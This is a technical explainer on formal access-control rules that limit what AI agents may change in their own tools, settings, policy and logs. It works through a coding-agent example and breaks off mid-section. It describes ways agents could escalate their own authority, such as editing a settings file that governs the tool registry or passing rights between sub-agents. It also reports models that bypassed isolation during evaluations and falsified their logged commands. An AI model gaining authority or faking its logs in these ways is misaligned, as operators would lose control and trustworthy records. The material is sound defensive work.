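# Formal specification of what AI agents may change in their own tools, settings and components

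## What an agent can change about itself, and what a permission must state

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands or calling web services, and receiving the results before the next step. Many agents can also edit the files that govern their own later behaviour. For example, a coding agent that keeps notes on a project loads them at the start of every session, so what it writes in one session affects its work in later ones. The same agent may be able to install tools, change its settings, or rewrite the rules on when it needs a person's approval.

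A formal specification of an agent's changes to itself is a set of rules, written in a language with an exact meaning, that marks each possible change as permitted, required or forbidden. Because the meaning is exact, a program can apply the rules to each change as it arises, and people can prove properties of the rules before relying on them. Computer scientists have worked on such rules since at least the 1970s, mostly for human users who shared a machine and its files. With agents, the rules may be stored in files that the agent can edit.

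### The parts of an agent

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, memory, tools, settings and the code that runs them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the most basic harness as a loop with some memory and tools. The harness passes a prompt to the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds back the result, and repeats.

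Changing the harness can greatly affect a model's performance. Gertler and colleagues cite a mobile-app development benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the gap is about five tasks, and the comparison did not equalise computing budgets. But GPT-4o, an older model, showed a similar gap on a different test, solving 21.5% of the hard tasks in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one.

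A component is any part of the model or harness that someone can change separately. For the purpose of writing rules, these are the ones that matter:

- the choice of model, with parameters such as temperature, which sets how random the output is;
- the instructions, which include the standing prompt and any project conventions that the harness loads with it;
- the memory, which survives from one step or session to the next;
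- the tools, together with the registry that lists them (*What makes a harness a harness* (2026) describes the registry as the catalogue of what the agent can do);
- the settings, such as time limits or network access;
- the sub-agents, which are further agents that the first one starts and gives part of the task;
- the policy, which is the set of formal rules that decides which actions are allowed, denied or sent to a person.

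Gertler and colleagues divide the harness differently, into eight components. Each must recur across systems, have its own mechanism or its own way of failing, and plausibly affect capability, safety, auditability or cost. They therefore separate the policy from the sandbox, the walled-off environment in which the agent's code runs. A process inside an intact sandbox can still delete a week's work from its own folder, which is a failure of permissions, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox. A rule that treats "security settings" as a single component would not distinguish between the two.

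Some designs leave nearly all of this open to change. In the system Seong and colleagues propose, a worker agent attempts a task, an evaluator agent scores the attempt, and a third agent edits the worker's harness before the next round. The third agent may change any code or configuration except the model's trained parameters. The score depends first on whether the worker completed the task and then on how long it took, so an approval step that kept the worker waiting would lower the score. A second loop can also edit the evaluator's prompt and the scoring function. The paper gives the algorithms but no test results, though the design is a fair example of what a self-modification policy has to handle.

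### Four kinds of setting

A coding agent might maintain a software repository for a company. The company is the operator, meaning it deploys the agent and writes its policy. The agent has a memory file, a tool registry, a settings file, a policy file and an audit log. Changing any of these is technically the same operation, writing a few bytes to disk, but the consequences differ greatly.

*The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) sorts an agent's settings by what changing them affects. Behavioural settings, such as answer length and temperature, govern how the agent works. State settings, such as how long it retains memories, govern what the agent keeps, and so affect privacy. Capability settings, such as which tools and plugins it has and whether it can reach the network, govern what the agent can do in future. Authority settings govern who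 can approve the agent's actions and what anyone can observe of them. They include permissions, the approval policy, the sandbox, and hooks, which are checks that a harness runs automatically at fixed points.

They class capability and authority changes as changes to the control plane, the part of a system that configures the rest. After a behavioural or state change, the agent's next action goes through the same checks as before. A capability change widens the range of actions that those checks have to handle, and an authority change alters the checks. For example, if the coding agent raises its temperature and its code gets worse, the tests still run, a person still has to approve the release, and someone can turn the temperature back down. If the agent switches off the approval step, the next release goes out without review, and so may the next change to the approval policy.

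For that reason Kunkel and Doosthosseini hold that an agent must never approve changes to its own authority, however little independence it has in other respects. They say it may draft a change, but a person or a separate policy layer should see how the change would affect current and future sessions, then apply it by a route the agent cannot use. Their paper is a position paper, and its prototype is a chat client in which the user confirms every change, so they support the fourfold division with argument, not with trials on coding agents. The problem it addresses is real, though. Gertler and colleagues used public documentation to compile a sample record for Claude Code, a widely used coding agent. The record lists permission rules and the sandbox setting among the parts that may change, subject to the authority of the user or a managed policy.

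Small changes of different kinds can also add up to a loss of control. For example, an agent might edit a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then give a new tool write access, and finally disable the approval requirement for that tool. Gertler and colleagues call this progressive envelope degradation, and note that the full loss of control need not be visible in any single step.

The division is least clear for memory. A memory entry is nominally state, but *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that stores untrusted tool output as a reusable rule, which then works as an instruction. The kind of a setting therefore depends on how the agent uses it as well as where it is stored. Settings are even harder to classify when a harness keeps them in ordinary files.

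### Competence, affordance and authority

Zhang and Zhang use three dimensions to cover the many ways an agent can change. Competence is what the agent can infer or plan. An affordance is an action the harness lets the agent express or request. Authority is the set of effects the surrounding system lets the agent produce.

Suppose the coding agent adds a deployment tool to its registry. It can now send a properly formed request to put a version on the live server, which it had no way to express before, so its affordances have grown. Whether the version reaches the server still depends on the same credentials and policy, so its authority is unchanged. Authority can also grow without new affordances, since the operator may grant the right to publish releases to an agent that has no tool for publishing them. A better model may plan a release more skilfully without gaining any new affordance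 or right.

Installing a tool thus need not change what the agent is allowed to affect. It can do so, however, if the tool brings its own password for the live server, or if it does more than its description suggests. Zhang and Zhang express the second danger in symbols. Write *Req(a)* for the set of protected effects that an action *a* requests, as checked at the point of the call, and *Eff(S, a)* for the effects that *a* really produces when the agent and its surroundings are in state *S*. Control over authority then depends on the condition

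*Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)*

which means that an action never produces an effect outside the ones it requested. A code formatter that quietly uploads the files it formats breaks the condition. The request mentions a local file, the result includes a network transfer, and a policy that judges only the request will have approved something it did not cover.

### The elements of a permission

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial of 1975, define a permission as a particular form of allowed access, for example permission to read a file as against permission to write it. The holder of a permission is a principal, which they also treat as the unit of accountability. Policy languages in current use keep this structure. One of them is Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services uses in its own products. *AutoCedar* (2026), a paper on generating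 Cedar policies automatically, sets out the form of a rule in one line:

```
effect (principal, action, resource) [when φ1] [unless φ2]
```

The effect is either `permit` or `forbid`. The running example calls this the *mode*, because "effect" already has a meaning in connection with authority. The bracket contains the actor, the action and its target, and φ1 and φ2 are conditions that are either true or false.

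A rule about self-modification has to settle the following points.

The subject of a permission is the principal that acts, and an agent is rarely the only principal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool endpoints. A rule that names only the main agent does not automatically cover a sub-agent.

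A permission must state both the component and the action allowed on it. "May change the policy file" is too coarse if the operator wants the agent to suggest changes but not make them, so the rule has to treat proposing and writing as different actions on the same component.

The condition is a test of the facts at the moment of the request. In Cedar, conditions can refer to attributes of the people and objects involved and to a context record that holds details such as the current time (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

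A Cedar rule cannot specify how an allowed action changes the later state, because Cedar policies have no side effects and the engine evaluates a request without changing anything. In the to-do application that Cutler and colleagues use as an example, a user called Andrew shares a list with the team of interns, which the policy allows because he owns the list. The application then adds the interns to the list's group of readers. When an intern called Aaron asks to read the list, the engine now allows it, although no rule has changed. The rule that let Andrew share the list doesn't include this effect. A developer can track such effects by hand in a to-do application, but nearly all of an agent's changes to itself affect later requests, and a rule that omits those effects omits what the operator most needs to examine.

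Finally, a policy needs a default. *Path Conditions and Principal Matching* (2014), a paper on access control, observes that a system must specify whether to allow or deny requests to which no rule applies. Cedar denies them. The usual argument for denial is that if the operator forgets a rule that should grant access, the agent is refused and someone notices. If the system instead allows requests by default and the operator forgets a prohibition, the agent gets through, and the gap may go unnoticed for a long time.

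### The monitor

A policy has force only if a monitor enforces it. The monitor is a program outside the agent's control that checks each action against the policy before the action takes effect. A line in the agent's instructions such as "never edit the log" does not enforce the policy. Gertler and colleagues treat such lines as context visible to the model, and reserve mandatory checks for hooks and other controls outside the model's discretion.

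Every protected action must also pass through the monitor, a condition called complete mediation. For agents, Surapani and colleagues place the check at each tool call, rather than giving the agent a broad credential at startup to use as it likes. A single route around the monitor violates the condition. If the coding agent can run shell commands that bypass the monitor, even a careful rule about the policy file protects that file only from agents that use the official editing tool.

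When several rules match the same request, the monitor must combine them. Cedar uses deny-overrides, which *How We Built Cedar* (2024) defines exactly. The engine allows a request if at least one `permit` rule matches and no `forbid` rule does, and denies it otherwise. In the to-do application, one rule lets any user create a list and another forbids interns to create lists, so Aaron, an intern, cannot create one. The order of the rules does not affect the result.

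If evaluating a Cedar rule produces an error, for instance because a condition refers to an attribute that does not exist, the engine ignores that rule. This is cautious for a `permit` rule, but ignoring a `forbid` rule removes the prohibition, and a matching `permit` rule will then let the request through. Cedar addresses this with a validator that checks rules against a declared list of types and attributes before they go into use.

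### The running example

The coding agent's policy has five rules. The agent may edit its memory. It may add tools from a list that the operator has signed. It may propose changes to the policy but not make them. It must install security updates to its tools within 24 hours of their release. It may never alter the audit log.

The state *s* of the agent consists of its memory, tools, settings, policy and log, plus a queue in which the monitor holds proposals for the operator. A rule has this form, with the parts in square brackets optional:

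```
mode subject action component [when condition] [within deadline] [then change]
```

The mode is `permit`, `forbid` or `require`. The action `write` covers every alteration of a component's content, including deletion, while `add` and `install` are narrower kinds of writing. The action `propose` leaves the component as it is. The policy then reads:

```
R1   permit  agent write(x) memory     then memory := x
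R2   permit  agent add(t) tools        when signed(t)


then tools := tools + t
R3a  permit  agent propose(c) policy   then queue := queue + c
R3b  forbid  agent write policy
R4   require agent install(u) tools    when security(u)


within 24h of release(u)


then tools := tools updated by u
R5   forbid  agent write log
D    default deny
```

A rule matches a request *r* when subject, action and component fit and the condition is true in *s*. The monitor decides as follows:

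```
allow(s, r)   if some permit rule in the policy of s matches r
              and no forbid rule in the policy of s matches r
deny(s, r)    otherwise
```

If the monitor allows a request, the `then` clause gives the next state. If it denies the request, the components stay as they were. In both cases the monitor adds an entry to the log. R5 does not prevent this, because it applies only to the agent. Rules for ordinary work on the repository, such as running tests, would take the same form.

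Suppose an agent asks to add a code checker that is on the signed list. R2 matches, so the tool is added to the registry. The condition `signed(t)` should refer to the exact version of the tool and not just its name, because Gertler and colleagues describe attacks in which a tool changes after vetting but is still trusted. The agent then adds a deployment tool from the same list and tries to deploy. R2 allowed the installation, which gave the agent a new affordance, but no rule gives it the authority to deploy, so D applies.

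Next the agent tries to lower the temperature in its settings file. None of the five rules covers settings, and the monitor denies by default, so it refuses this request too, although the change is harmless. The agent can propose a new rule, `permit agent write settings`, which R3a places in the queue. If the operator accepts it and changes the policy file by a separate route, the same request will succeed. Since the policy is part of the state, the same request can receive different answers at different times. The new rule is also broader than the agent needs, because it covers network access as well as temperature.

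R3b and R5 guard against operator mistakes. D already refuses the actions they forbid, but if someone adds a rule that permits the agent to write any component, D no longer protects the policy file and the log. R3b and R5 still do, because a `forbid` rule overrides every `permit`. R5 does not apply to a sub-agent, which is a different subject, so only D protects the log from it.

Unlike the others, R4 cannot be enforced by having the monitor refuse a request. An agent breaches R4 by failing to make a request, so someone has to compare the log with the clock to detect the breach. R4 also grants no access, so under the policy as it stands the monitor would refuse the installation that R4 requires.

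R5 protects log entries from the agent but does not ensure that they are true. In July 2026, OpenAI's models bypassed isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised outside systems. According to Gertler and colleagues, independent investigators later found that agents had circulated techniques for making the recorded commands differ from those they ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained such falsifications, all small in scale. The investigators also saw attempts to alter earlier entries, but did not establish that any had succeeded in the period they covered. The coding agent's monitor should therefore write each log entry from the action it let through, not from the agent's account of that action.

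## Access-control models and the question of who can acquire which right

Suppose the operator lets the coding agent write to its own settings file, as the agent proposed. Whether the agent can then gain control of its tools or policy depends on what the new right lets it do, perhaps several steps later. Access-control theory represents rights in a table and treats this as a question of which tables can follow from the present one under the rules for changing it.

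### The access matrix

An access matrix has a row for each subject (a party that can act) and a column for each object (a thing that subjects can act on). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In a specification of self-modification, the agent is a subject and its own components are objects.

For the running example, assume that the operator may write everything except the log, and that the monitor may append entries to the queue and the log. The matrix is then:

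| | memory | tools | settings | policy | queue | log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | write | add | – | propose | – | – |
| operator | write | write | write | write | write | – |
| monitor | – | – | – | – | append | append |

A row of the access matrix shows everything one subject can do, and a column shows every subject that can affect one object. An operator worried about the policy file would therefore read down its column.

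The matrix cannot represent the 24-hour deadline in R4 or the condition in R2 that a tool must be signed. It also does not distinguish a prohibition from a missing rule, since the agent's cell is empty both for the log, where R5 forbids writing, and for settings, which no rule covers. The matrix records only the rights that exist now, so the rules for changing it must be specified separately.

### Commands that change the matrix

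*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes the rules for changing an access matrix. Its model has a finite set of rights and a finite set of commands. Each command has parameters, a list of tests and a list of operations. A test checks that a particular right is in a particular cell of the matrix. There are six operations: enter a right into a cell, delete a right from a cell, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject, and destroy an object.

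In one of their examples, the owner of a file gives another subject the right to write it:

```
command CONFER_write(owner, friend, file)
  if own in (owner, file)
  then enter write into (friend, file)
end
```

If any test fails, the command changes nothing. Commands contain no loops or branches, and they cannot test that a right is absent. The model does not fix the order in which commands run, because users of a real system act in an unpredictable order. Every subject counts as an object, since one subject can hold rights over another.

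For the coding agent, starting a sub-agent corresponds to creating a subject. The new subject begins with an empty row and column, and the same command may then enter rights into them. The `then` clauses in the running example have a similar effect, and some policy languages include such clauses in their rules.

### The safety question

Harrison and colleagues call a matrix unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands can enter that right into a cell that did not contain it. Before checking a matrix, they remove the subjects that the person checking it trusts, because an owner can always give a right away and nearly every matrix would otherwise be unsafe. In the running example, the operator is the trusted subject, so the question is which rights the agent can obtain without the operator's help.

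The 1976 definition counts it as a leak when a subject loses a right it held at the start and then regains it, and also when a command enters a right and deletes it again before finishing. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, argue that most people want to know whether a right that was missing from a cell at the start can be there after a command has finished. They separate six versions of the question, according to whether it uses the 1976 definition or this narrower one, and whether it concerns a right in general, a right over one object, or one subject's right over one object. An operator usually needs to answer the most specific version, which is whether a given agent can ever hold a given right over a given component.

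### Why no program can answer it in general

Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer the safety question for every system of commands. Their proof shows that a matrix can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a tape of cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. At each step it looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in a finite table, then writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it will ever enter a chosen final state.

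The machine's situation fits into a matrix as follows:

- each tape cell that the machine has visited becomes a subject, and each of these subjects holds the right `own` over the next, which keeps the cells in order;
- the symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself;
- the machine's state becomes a right that the subject under the head holds over itself;
- the last subject holds a right called `end` over itself.

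Each entry in the machine's table becomes one or two commands. Suppose that in state *q*, on reading *X*, the machine writes *Y*, moves left and enters state *p*. With `here` for the subject under the head and `left` for the one before it, the command is:

```
command MOVE_LEFT(left, here)
  if X in (here, here) and q in (here, here) and own in (left, here)
  then delete X from (here, here)
       enter Y into (here, here)
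       delete q from (here, here)
       enter p into (left, left)
end
```

If the tape reads W X Y Z and the head is on the second cell in state *q*, the command produces W Y Y Z with the head on the first cell in state *p*. When the head moves right past the last subject, another command creates a new subject to extend the tape. At most one command applies at any time, so the matrix follows the machine exactly. The right for the final state appears in the matrix only if the machine enters that state. A program that could always answer the safety question could therefore determine whether any Turing machine enters its final state, which is impossible.

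Narrowing the question to one subject and one object does not make it easier to answer. Tripunitara and Li show that a program that answers the narrow question could also be used to answer the broad one. To learn whether a right can spread to any object, one would run the program on each existing object and then on one that does not exist yet. One new object is enough because all new objects start out alike. The same method works for subjects.

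Even if an operator fixes the commands and varies only the initial rights, there may be no program that can answer the safety question for every starting matrix. This is because some Turing machines can imitate every other Turing machine, and encoding one of them produces a fixed set of commands for which no such program exists.

### Restricted systems

The proof does not show that any particular agent is impossible to check. Harrison and colleagues compare the situation to programming languages. No program can decide for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, meaning that it gives some sentence two readings. But any grammar that passes a certain test is guaranteed to be unambiguous, and most programming languages have grammars that pass. The practical task is to find restrictions on commands that make the safety question answerable.

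They studied some restrictions themselves. Harrison and Ruzzo later looked at systems in which nothing is ever deleted, and Bishop reports their results in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model*. The table combines both sets of results.

| Restriction on the commands | Can a program always answer the safety question? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No command creates a subject or object | Yes, but the problem is PSPACE-complete |
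| Each command performs a single operation | Yes, but the problem is NP-complete |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each has at most two tests | No |
| No command deletes or destroys anything, and each has at most one test | Yes |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the known methods for solving them can take exponential time. A program can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method always finds one quickly.

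Any real machine can hold only a limited number of files or sub-agents, so in practice the safety question is always decidable. It can still be very hard to answer, even when no command creates anything, as the second row of the table shows.

Harrison and colleagues call the systems in the third row mono-operational. In such a system one command cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so a long chain of new subjects achieves nothing that one new subject could not. Deletions are also unnecessary, because no command tests for the absence of a right. The shortest route to a leak therefore has at most

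*g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1

steps, where *g* is the number of rights, |*S*| the number of subjects and |*O*| the number of objects. The matrix above has four rights, three subjects and nine objects (the subjects count too), which gives 161 steps. A program can search up to that limit and stop. For any one fixed set of commands, it can do so in time polynomial in the size of the matrix.

Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the proof. Under the 1976 definition, deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak, so a program cannot ignore deletions. They repaired the proof with a somewhat higher limit, and the result still holds. The original proof is correct if the question is restricted to rights missing at the start.

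Harrison and colleagues considered mono-operational systems unrealistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations, as does starting a sub-agent and giving it access to a folder. They also noted that listing the steps that lead to a leak proves a mono-operational system unsafe, but there is probably no guarantee that a safe one has a short proof of its safety.

Restrictions on creating subjects are more useful. Bishop describes a class of systems in which a new subject never has more rights than its creator, and different types of subject cannot create one another in a circle. The safety question is decidable for these systems. A coding agent would meet both conditions if its sub-agents received no more rights than it has and could not start agents of the main agent's type.

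### The take-grant model

The take-grant model makes the question easier by fixing the commands in advance. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, the first linear-time result of this kind came from Jones, Lipton and Snyder in 1976, the same year as the undecidability proof. Linear time means that doubling the size of the system roughly doubles the work.

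The model represents the matrix as a graph. Subjects and objects are points, and an arrow from *x* to *y* is labelled with the rights *x* holds over *y*. The right `take` over *y* lets a subject copy any right *y* holds. The right `grant` over *y* lets a subject give *y* any right the subject holds. A subject can also create new points with any rights over them, and give up any of its own rights.

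These rules have consequences that are easy to miss. Suppose the main agent holds `grant` over a sub-agent, and the sub-agent may write the tool registry. The main agent can give rights to the sub-agent, but it has no `take` right with which to copy any back. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives a four-step derivation that also works here:

1. The main agent creates a new object with `take` and `grant` over it.
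2. It gives the sub-agent `grant` over that object.
3. The sub-agent gives the object its right to write the registry.
4. The main agent takes that right from the object.

If two subjects cooperate, rights can pass between them whichever way the `take` or `grant` arrow points. In a graph made up only of subjects, *x* can obtain a right over *y* exactly when a chain of these arrows, pointing in any direction, connects *x* to a subject that already holds the right. If the chain also passes through objects, which cannot act, the directions matter. For example, two groups of subjects can exchange rights along a path of objects if all the arrows on it are `take` arrows pointing the same way. Snyder lists the arrow patterns that allow rights to pass, and a program can check for them in linear time.

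Snyder also distinguishes sharing from theft, in which a subject acquires a right without any original holder granting it. Theft by a subject that does not yet hold the right is possible if and only if that subject can obtain `take` over a holder. If the recipient is an object, a subject must obtain `take` over a holder and pass the right on. An original holder may still help by accident, by granting some other right. Snyder shows how to compute the smallest number of subjects that must act for a transfer to succeed. An operator could use this to find out whether one compromised sub-agent is enough or several would have to work together.

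The model has two limits that affect self-modification. First, Bishop notes that a subject in the model cannot hold rights over itself, so a specification has to represent the agent's components as separate points, as the matrix above does. Second, the four rules cover only rights, and information can travel without a transfer of rights. If a sub-agent writes a file that the main agent reads, neither agent gains a right, but the sub-agent's text may still influence what the main agent does. Bishop gives a second set of rules for tracing such flows.

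### Administrative roles

Large organisations rarely assign rights to people one at a time. In role-based access control, permissions belong to roles such as "engineer", and users receive roles. Administrative role-based access control adds rules about who may change these assignments. One well-known version is ARBAC97. Armando and Ranise (2010), in *Automated Symbolic Analysis of ARBAC-Policies*, study the part of it that decides which users hold which roles. It has two kinds of rule:

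```
can_assign (admin role, precondition, new role)
can_revoke (admin role, role)
```

A `can_assign` rule lets members of the admin role give the new role to any user who meets the precondition, which lists roles the user must or must not hold. A `can_revoke` rule lets members of the admin role remove the role from any user.

In their example, a manager may make a full-time engineer a project leader, and a member of human resources may make anyone full-time. Bob is a manager, Carol works in human resources, and Alice is a part-time engineer. No rule lets anyone make a part-time engineer a project leader directly, but Carol can make Alice full-time, and Bob can then make her a project leader. If the operator trusts Carol and excludes her actions from the analysis, Alice cannot become a project leader under that analysis, because nobody else can make her full-time.

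The reachability problem is to determine whether any sequence of assignments and removals gives a particular user a particular role or permission. *Reachability Analysis for Attributes in ABAC with Group Hierarchy* (Gupta and Sandhu, 2021) reports that earlier researchers found the problem PSPACE-complete in general, but NP-complete or solvable in polynomial time in special cases. The paper proves that the problem is also PSPACE-complete for a later model in which users acquire attributes directly or by joining groups, and it gives polynomial-time algorithms for some restricted versions.

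An example from Gupta and Sandhu shows why reading the rules is not enough to tell who can acquire which right. An administrator may give a user access to room 1.02 only if she is a graduate student and does not have access to room 2.01. She can become a graduate student only by joining a certain group, and another rule allows that group to receive access to room 2.01. She can still get access to both rooms if she joins the group, receives access to room 1.02, and then gains room 2.01 when an administrator adds it to the group. This works because the precondition applies only at the moment the administrator grants access to room 1.02. They propose reachability analysis to find such sequences.

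### Turning reachability into satisfiability checks

A satisfiability check determines whether any situation could make a formula true, and programs called solvers do this automatically. The simplest way to use a solver here is to write a formula stating that the goal is reachable in *n* steps, then try *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The solver eventually finds a route if one exists, but otherwise the search never ends.

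Armando and Ranise avoid this by working backwards from the goal. Write *ua* for the current assignment of users to roles, *ua′* for the assignment after one step, and *τ* for the rules. If the formula *K* describes a set of states, the states from which one step leads into that set are

*Pre(τ, K) = ∃ua′. (τ(ua, ua′) ∧ K(ua′))*

The procedure starts with the formula for the goal and uses the solver to check whether an initial state satisfies it. If one does, the goal is reachable. Otherwise the procedure computes *Pre* and checks whether the result contains any states not already covered. If not, the goal is unreachable and the search stops. If so, the procedure repeats the first check with the new formula.

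The goal is for Alice to be a project leader. One step earlier, there must be a manager and Alice must be a full-time engineer, which is false at the start. Two steps earlier, there must be a manager and a member of human resources, and Alice must be an engineer. This is true at the start, so the goal is reachable in two steps. If Carol is excluded, someone else must be in human resources. No one else is, and no rule can appoint anyone, so going back further adds no new states and the search ends.

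The method works because *Pre* always produces formulas of a restricted kind, for which solvers can settle every check. Armando and Ranise also prove that the search always stops. Their result holds for any finite number of users and roles, so an organisation need not repeat the analysis each time someone joins. These guarantees depend on a limit on preconditions. A rule can require that a user has not received a role directly, but in general it cannot also require that the user lacks every more senior role that includes it.

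The prototype's two developers tested it against an earlier tool on randomly generated policies. In the set that varied the number of roles in the goal, both tools solved every problem within the 30-minute limit. The prototype was slower for goals of one or two roles, about equal for three and faster for four. The tests were preliminary, and they did not test the method's main advantage because the policies had fixed numbers of users and roles.

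### A settings file that controls the tool registry

Suppose the settings file, which the coding agent may now write, also contains a line called `registry_writers`, which lists the subjects that may write the tool registry. At the start it lists only the operator. The policy has two new rules:

```
R6   permit agent write(x) settings   then settings := x
R7   permit s write(x) tools
         when s in registry_writers(settings)
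         then tools := x
```

Here *s* stands for any subject. Neither rule names the agent as a writer of the registry, and someone who reviewed them separately might approve both.

To analyse them with the 1976 model, give the settings file a right called `governs` over the tools. This right is only a mark, which records that the contents of one file decide who may write the other. The settings file needs a row in the matrix to hold the mark, so it has to count as a subject, although it never acts. Harrison and colleagues treat files in the same way when they model Unix permissions. Editing the list then corresponds to two commands:

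```
command LIST(a, f, p, t)
  if write in (a, f) and governs in (f, t)
  then enter write into (p, t)
end

command UNLIST(a, f, p, t)
  if write in (a, f) and governs in (f, t)
  then delete write from (p, t)
end
```

Assume that the operator takes no action and that the agent lists or removes only itself and the operator. Four matrices are then reachable, and they differ only in the column for tools:

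| Matrix | Agent's rights over tools | Operator's rights over tools | How the agent reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | add | write | starting point |
| M1 | add, write | write | from M0, it lists itself |
| M2 | add, write | – | from M1, it removes the operator |
| M3 | add | – | from M0, it removes the operator |

In M1 the agent can install any tool, because R7 does not require a signature. In M2 it has also blocked the operator's access to the registry, at least until the operator edits the settings file.

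Adding the rule `forbid agent write tools` stops the agent from using R7. But `write` includes adding and installing, so the new rule also overrides R2, and the agent can no longer add even signed tools. The rule also does not name sub-agents, so the agent could still list one.

It is better to move the list into the policy file, which R3b already prevents the agent from writing:

```
R7   permit s write(x) tools
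         when s in registry_writers(policy)
         then tools := x
```

R6 is unchanged, so the agent can still change the temperature. Network access should also move out of the settings file, since R6 exposes it in the same way. In the matrix, the `governs` mark moves from the settings row to the policy row, and the two commands do not change.

Running `LIST` or `UNLIST` on the tools now requires the right to write the policy, which only the operator holds. No program can decide for all systems whether an agent can acquire a given right, but a short argument settles the question here. `LIST` can enter `write` only into a column that contains a `governs` mark. The policy column has none, and no command creates one. So the agent can never write the policy, and the tools column stays as it is in M0 while the operator takes no action. This holds for any number of new sub-agents, provided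 that the command which starts them enters neither `governs` over any component nor `write` over the policy or the tools.

The backward search gives the same result. The goal is that the agent can write the tools. Under the original rules, the state one step earlier must satisfy

*∃a. (a ≠ operator ∧ write(a, settings))*

which is true at the start, because the agent itself can write the settings. After the repair, the condition becomes

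*∃a. (a ≠ operator ∧ write(a, policy))*

which is false at the start. Since no command can make it true, another step back adds no new states, and the search ends with the answer "unreachable".

This answer assumes that the operator does not change the policy. The agent can still propose a new entry for `registry_writers`, and if the operator accepts it, the agent gets the right. The operator therefore needs a separate way to judge which policy updates are safe to accept.

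The answer also depends on whether the matrix includes every file the harness reads. Tripunitara and Li point out that programs often identify configuration files by name and create them if they are missing, so a safety question may have to cover files that do not exist yet. For example, the harness might look for an optional file that overrides the policy. If the agent can create a file with that name, it can add itself to the list without changing the policy file.

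Bishop distinguishes a safe model from a secure system, which must also implement the model correctly. An implementation can fall short on revocation. Some systems check the policy once and then issue a capability, an unforgeable token that a subject presents each time it uses a right. Chaudhuri (2008), in *On Secure Distributed Implementations of Dynamic Access Control*, shows that a subject can keep using such a token after the right is revoked. If the coding agent had listed itself before the repair and obtained a token for the registry, moving the list and removing the agent's name would not stop it from writing to the registry. Chaudhuri solves this with a shared clock. Every token expires at the next tick, and policy changes take effect only at a tick, so no token is still valid after the policy it was issued under changes.

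## Rules that state how an action changes what is allowed next

The analysis of the settings file depended on two commands, `LIST` and `UNLIST`, that appear nowhere in the policy. Writing them requires knowing how the harness uses the file. *A Logic for State-Modifying Authorization Policies* (Becker and Nanz, 2007) describes the same gap in the authorization languages of its time. A program could check a request against the policy, but after the request was granted, hand-written code often updated the records that later decisions depended on.

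Their example is a company that makes a payment only if one manager initiates it and a different manager authorizes it. The policy can determine who is a manager, but the fact that Alan initiated payment P123 is recorded only because a programmer wrote a procedure to insert it. Changing the payment rule may therefore require changing the code, and a tool that analyses only the policy misses the part of the rule that is in the code. Some policy languages still have this gap. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes Cedar as stateless by design and leaves rules that require a completed sequence of earlier actions to future work.

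### A rule with conditions and effects

Becker and Nanz call their logic SMP. In SMP, the authorization state is a finite set of facts, such as `signed(checker)`. A rule for a request lists conditions on the facts, followed by the changes to make if the conditions hold. Rule R2 of the running example, which lets the agent add signed tools, becomes:

```
add(agent, T) ← signed(T) ⊗ +installed(T)
```

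The variable `T` stands for any tool. `+` inserts a fact, `−` removes one, and `⊗` means "and then". A condition can use `¬` to require that a fact is absent, which the commands of Harrison and colleagues cannot do.

SMP restricts rules so that each request has only one possible effect. Every variable in the effects must also occur in the request, no rule may insert and remove the same fact, and two rules for the same request must have the same effects. A request also cannot trigger another request.

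With removal, a rule can describe a permission that the agent uses up. Suppose the operator sometimes issues a ticket that lets the agent switch on network access once:

```
issue(operator)    ← +ticket(agent)
openNetwork(agent) ← ticket(agent) ⊗ −ticket(agent) ⊗ +network(on)
```

Using the ticket consumes it, so the agent needs another before it can repeat the request. The ticket limits how often the agent may switch the network on, but limiting how long the network stays on would require another rule.

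The meaning of these rules comes from Transaction Logic, an existing logic for database updates. In ordinary logic a formula is true or false in one state. In Transaction Logic it is true or false of a sequence of states. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are sets of facts, then:

- *p* is true of *B*₁ if *B*₁ contains *p*, and ¬*p* is true if it does not;
- +*p* is true of *B*₁, *B*₂ if *B*₂ = *B*₁ ∪ {*p*};
- −*p* is true of *B*₁, *B*₂ if *B*₂ = *B*₁ \ {*p*};
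- φ ⊗ ψ is true of a sequence if φ is true of a first part and ψ of the rest, where the last state of the first part is also the first state of the rest.

A request is true of a sequence of states if the right-hand side of one of its rules is true of that sequence. For example, `openNetwork(agent)` is true of the sequence {`ticket(agent)`}, {}, {`network(on)`}. It is not true of any sequence that starts without a ticket, so the monitor refuses the request in that case.

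### Finding the requests that lead to a state

An operator usually wants to know what a series of requests can achieve. Becker and Nanz give a proof system for statements of the form

{*D*₁} *S* {*D*₂}

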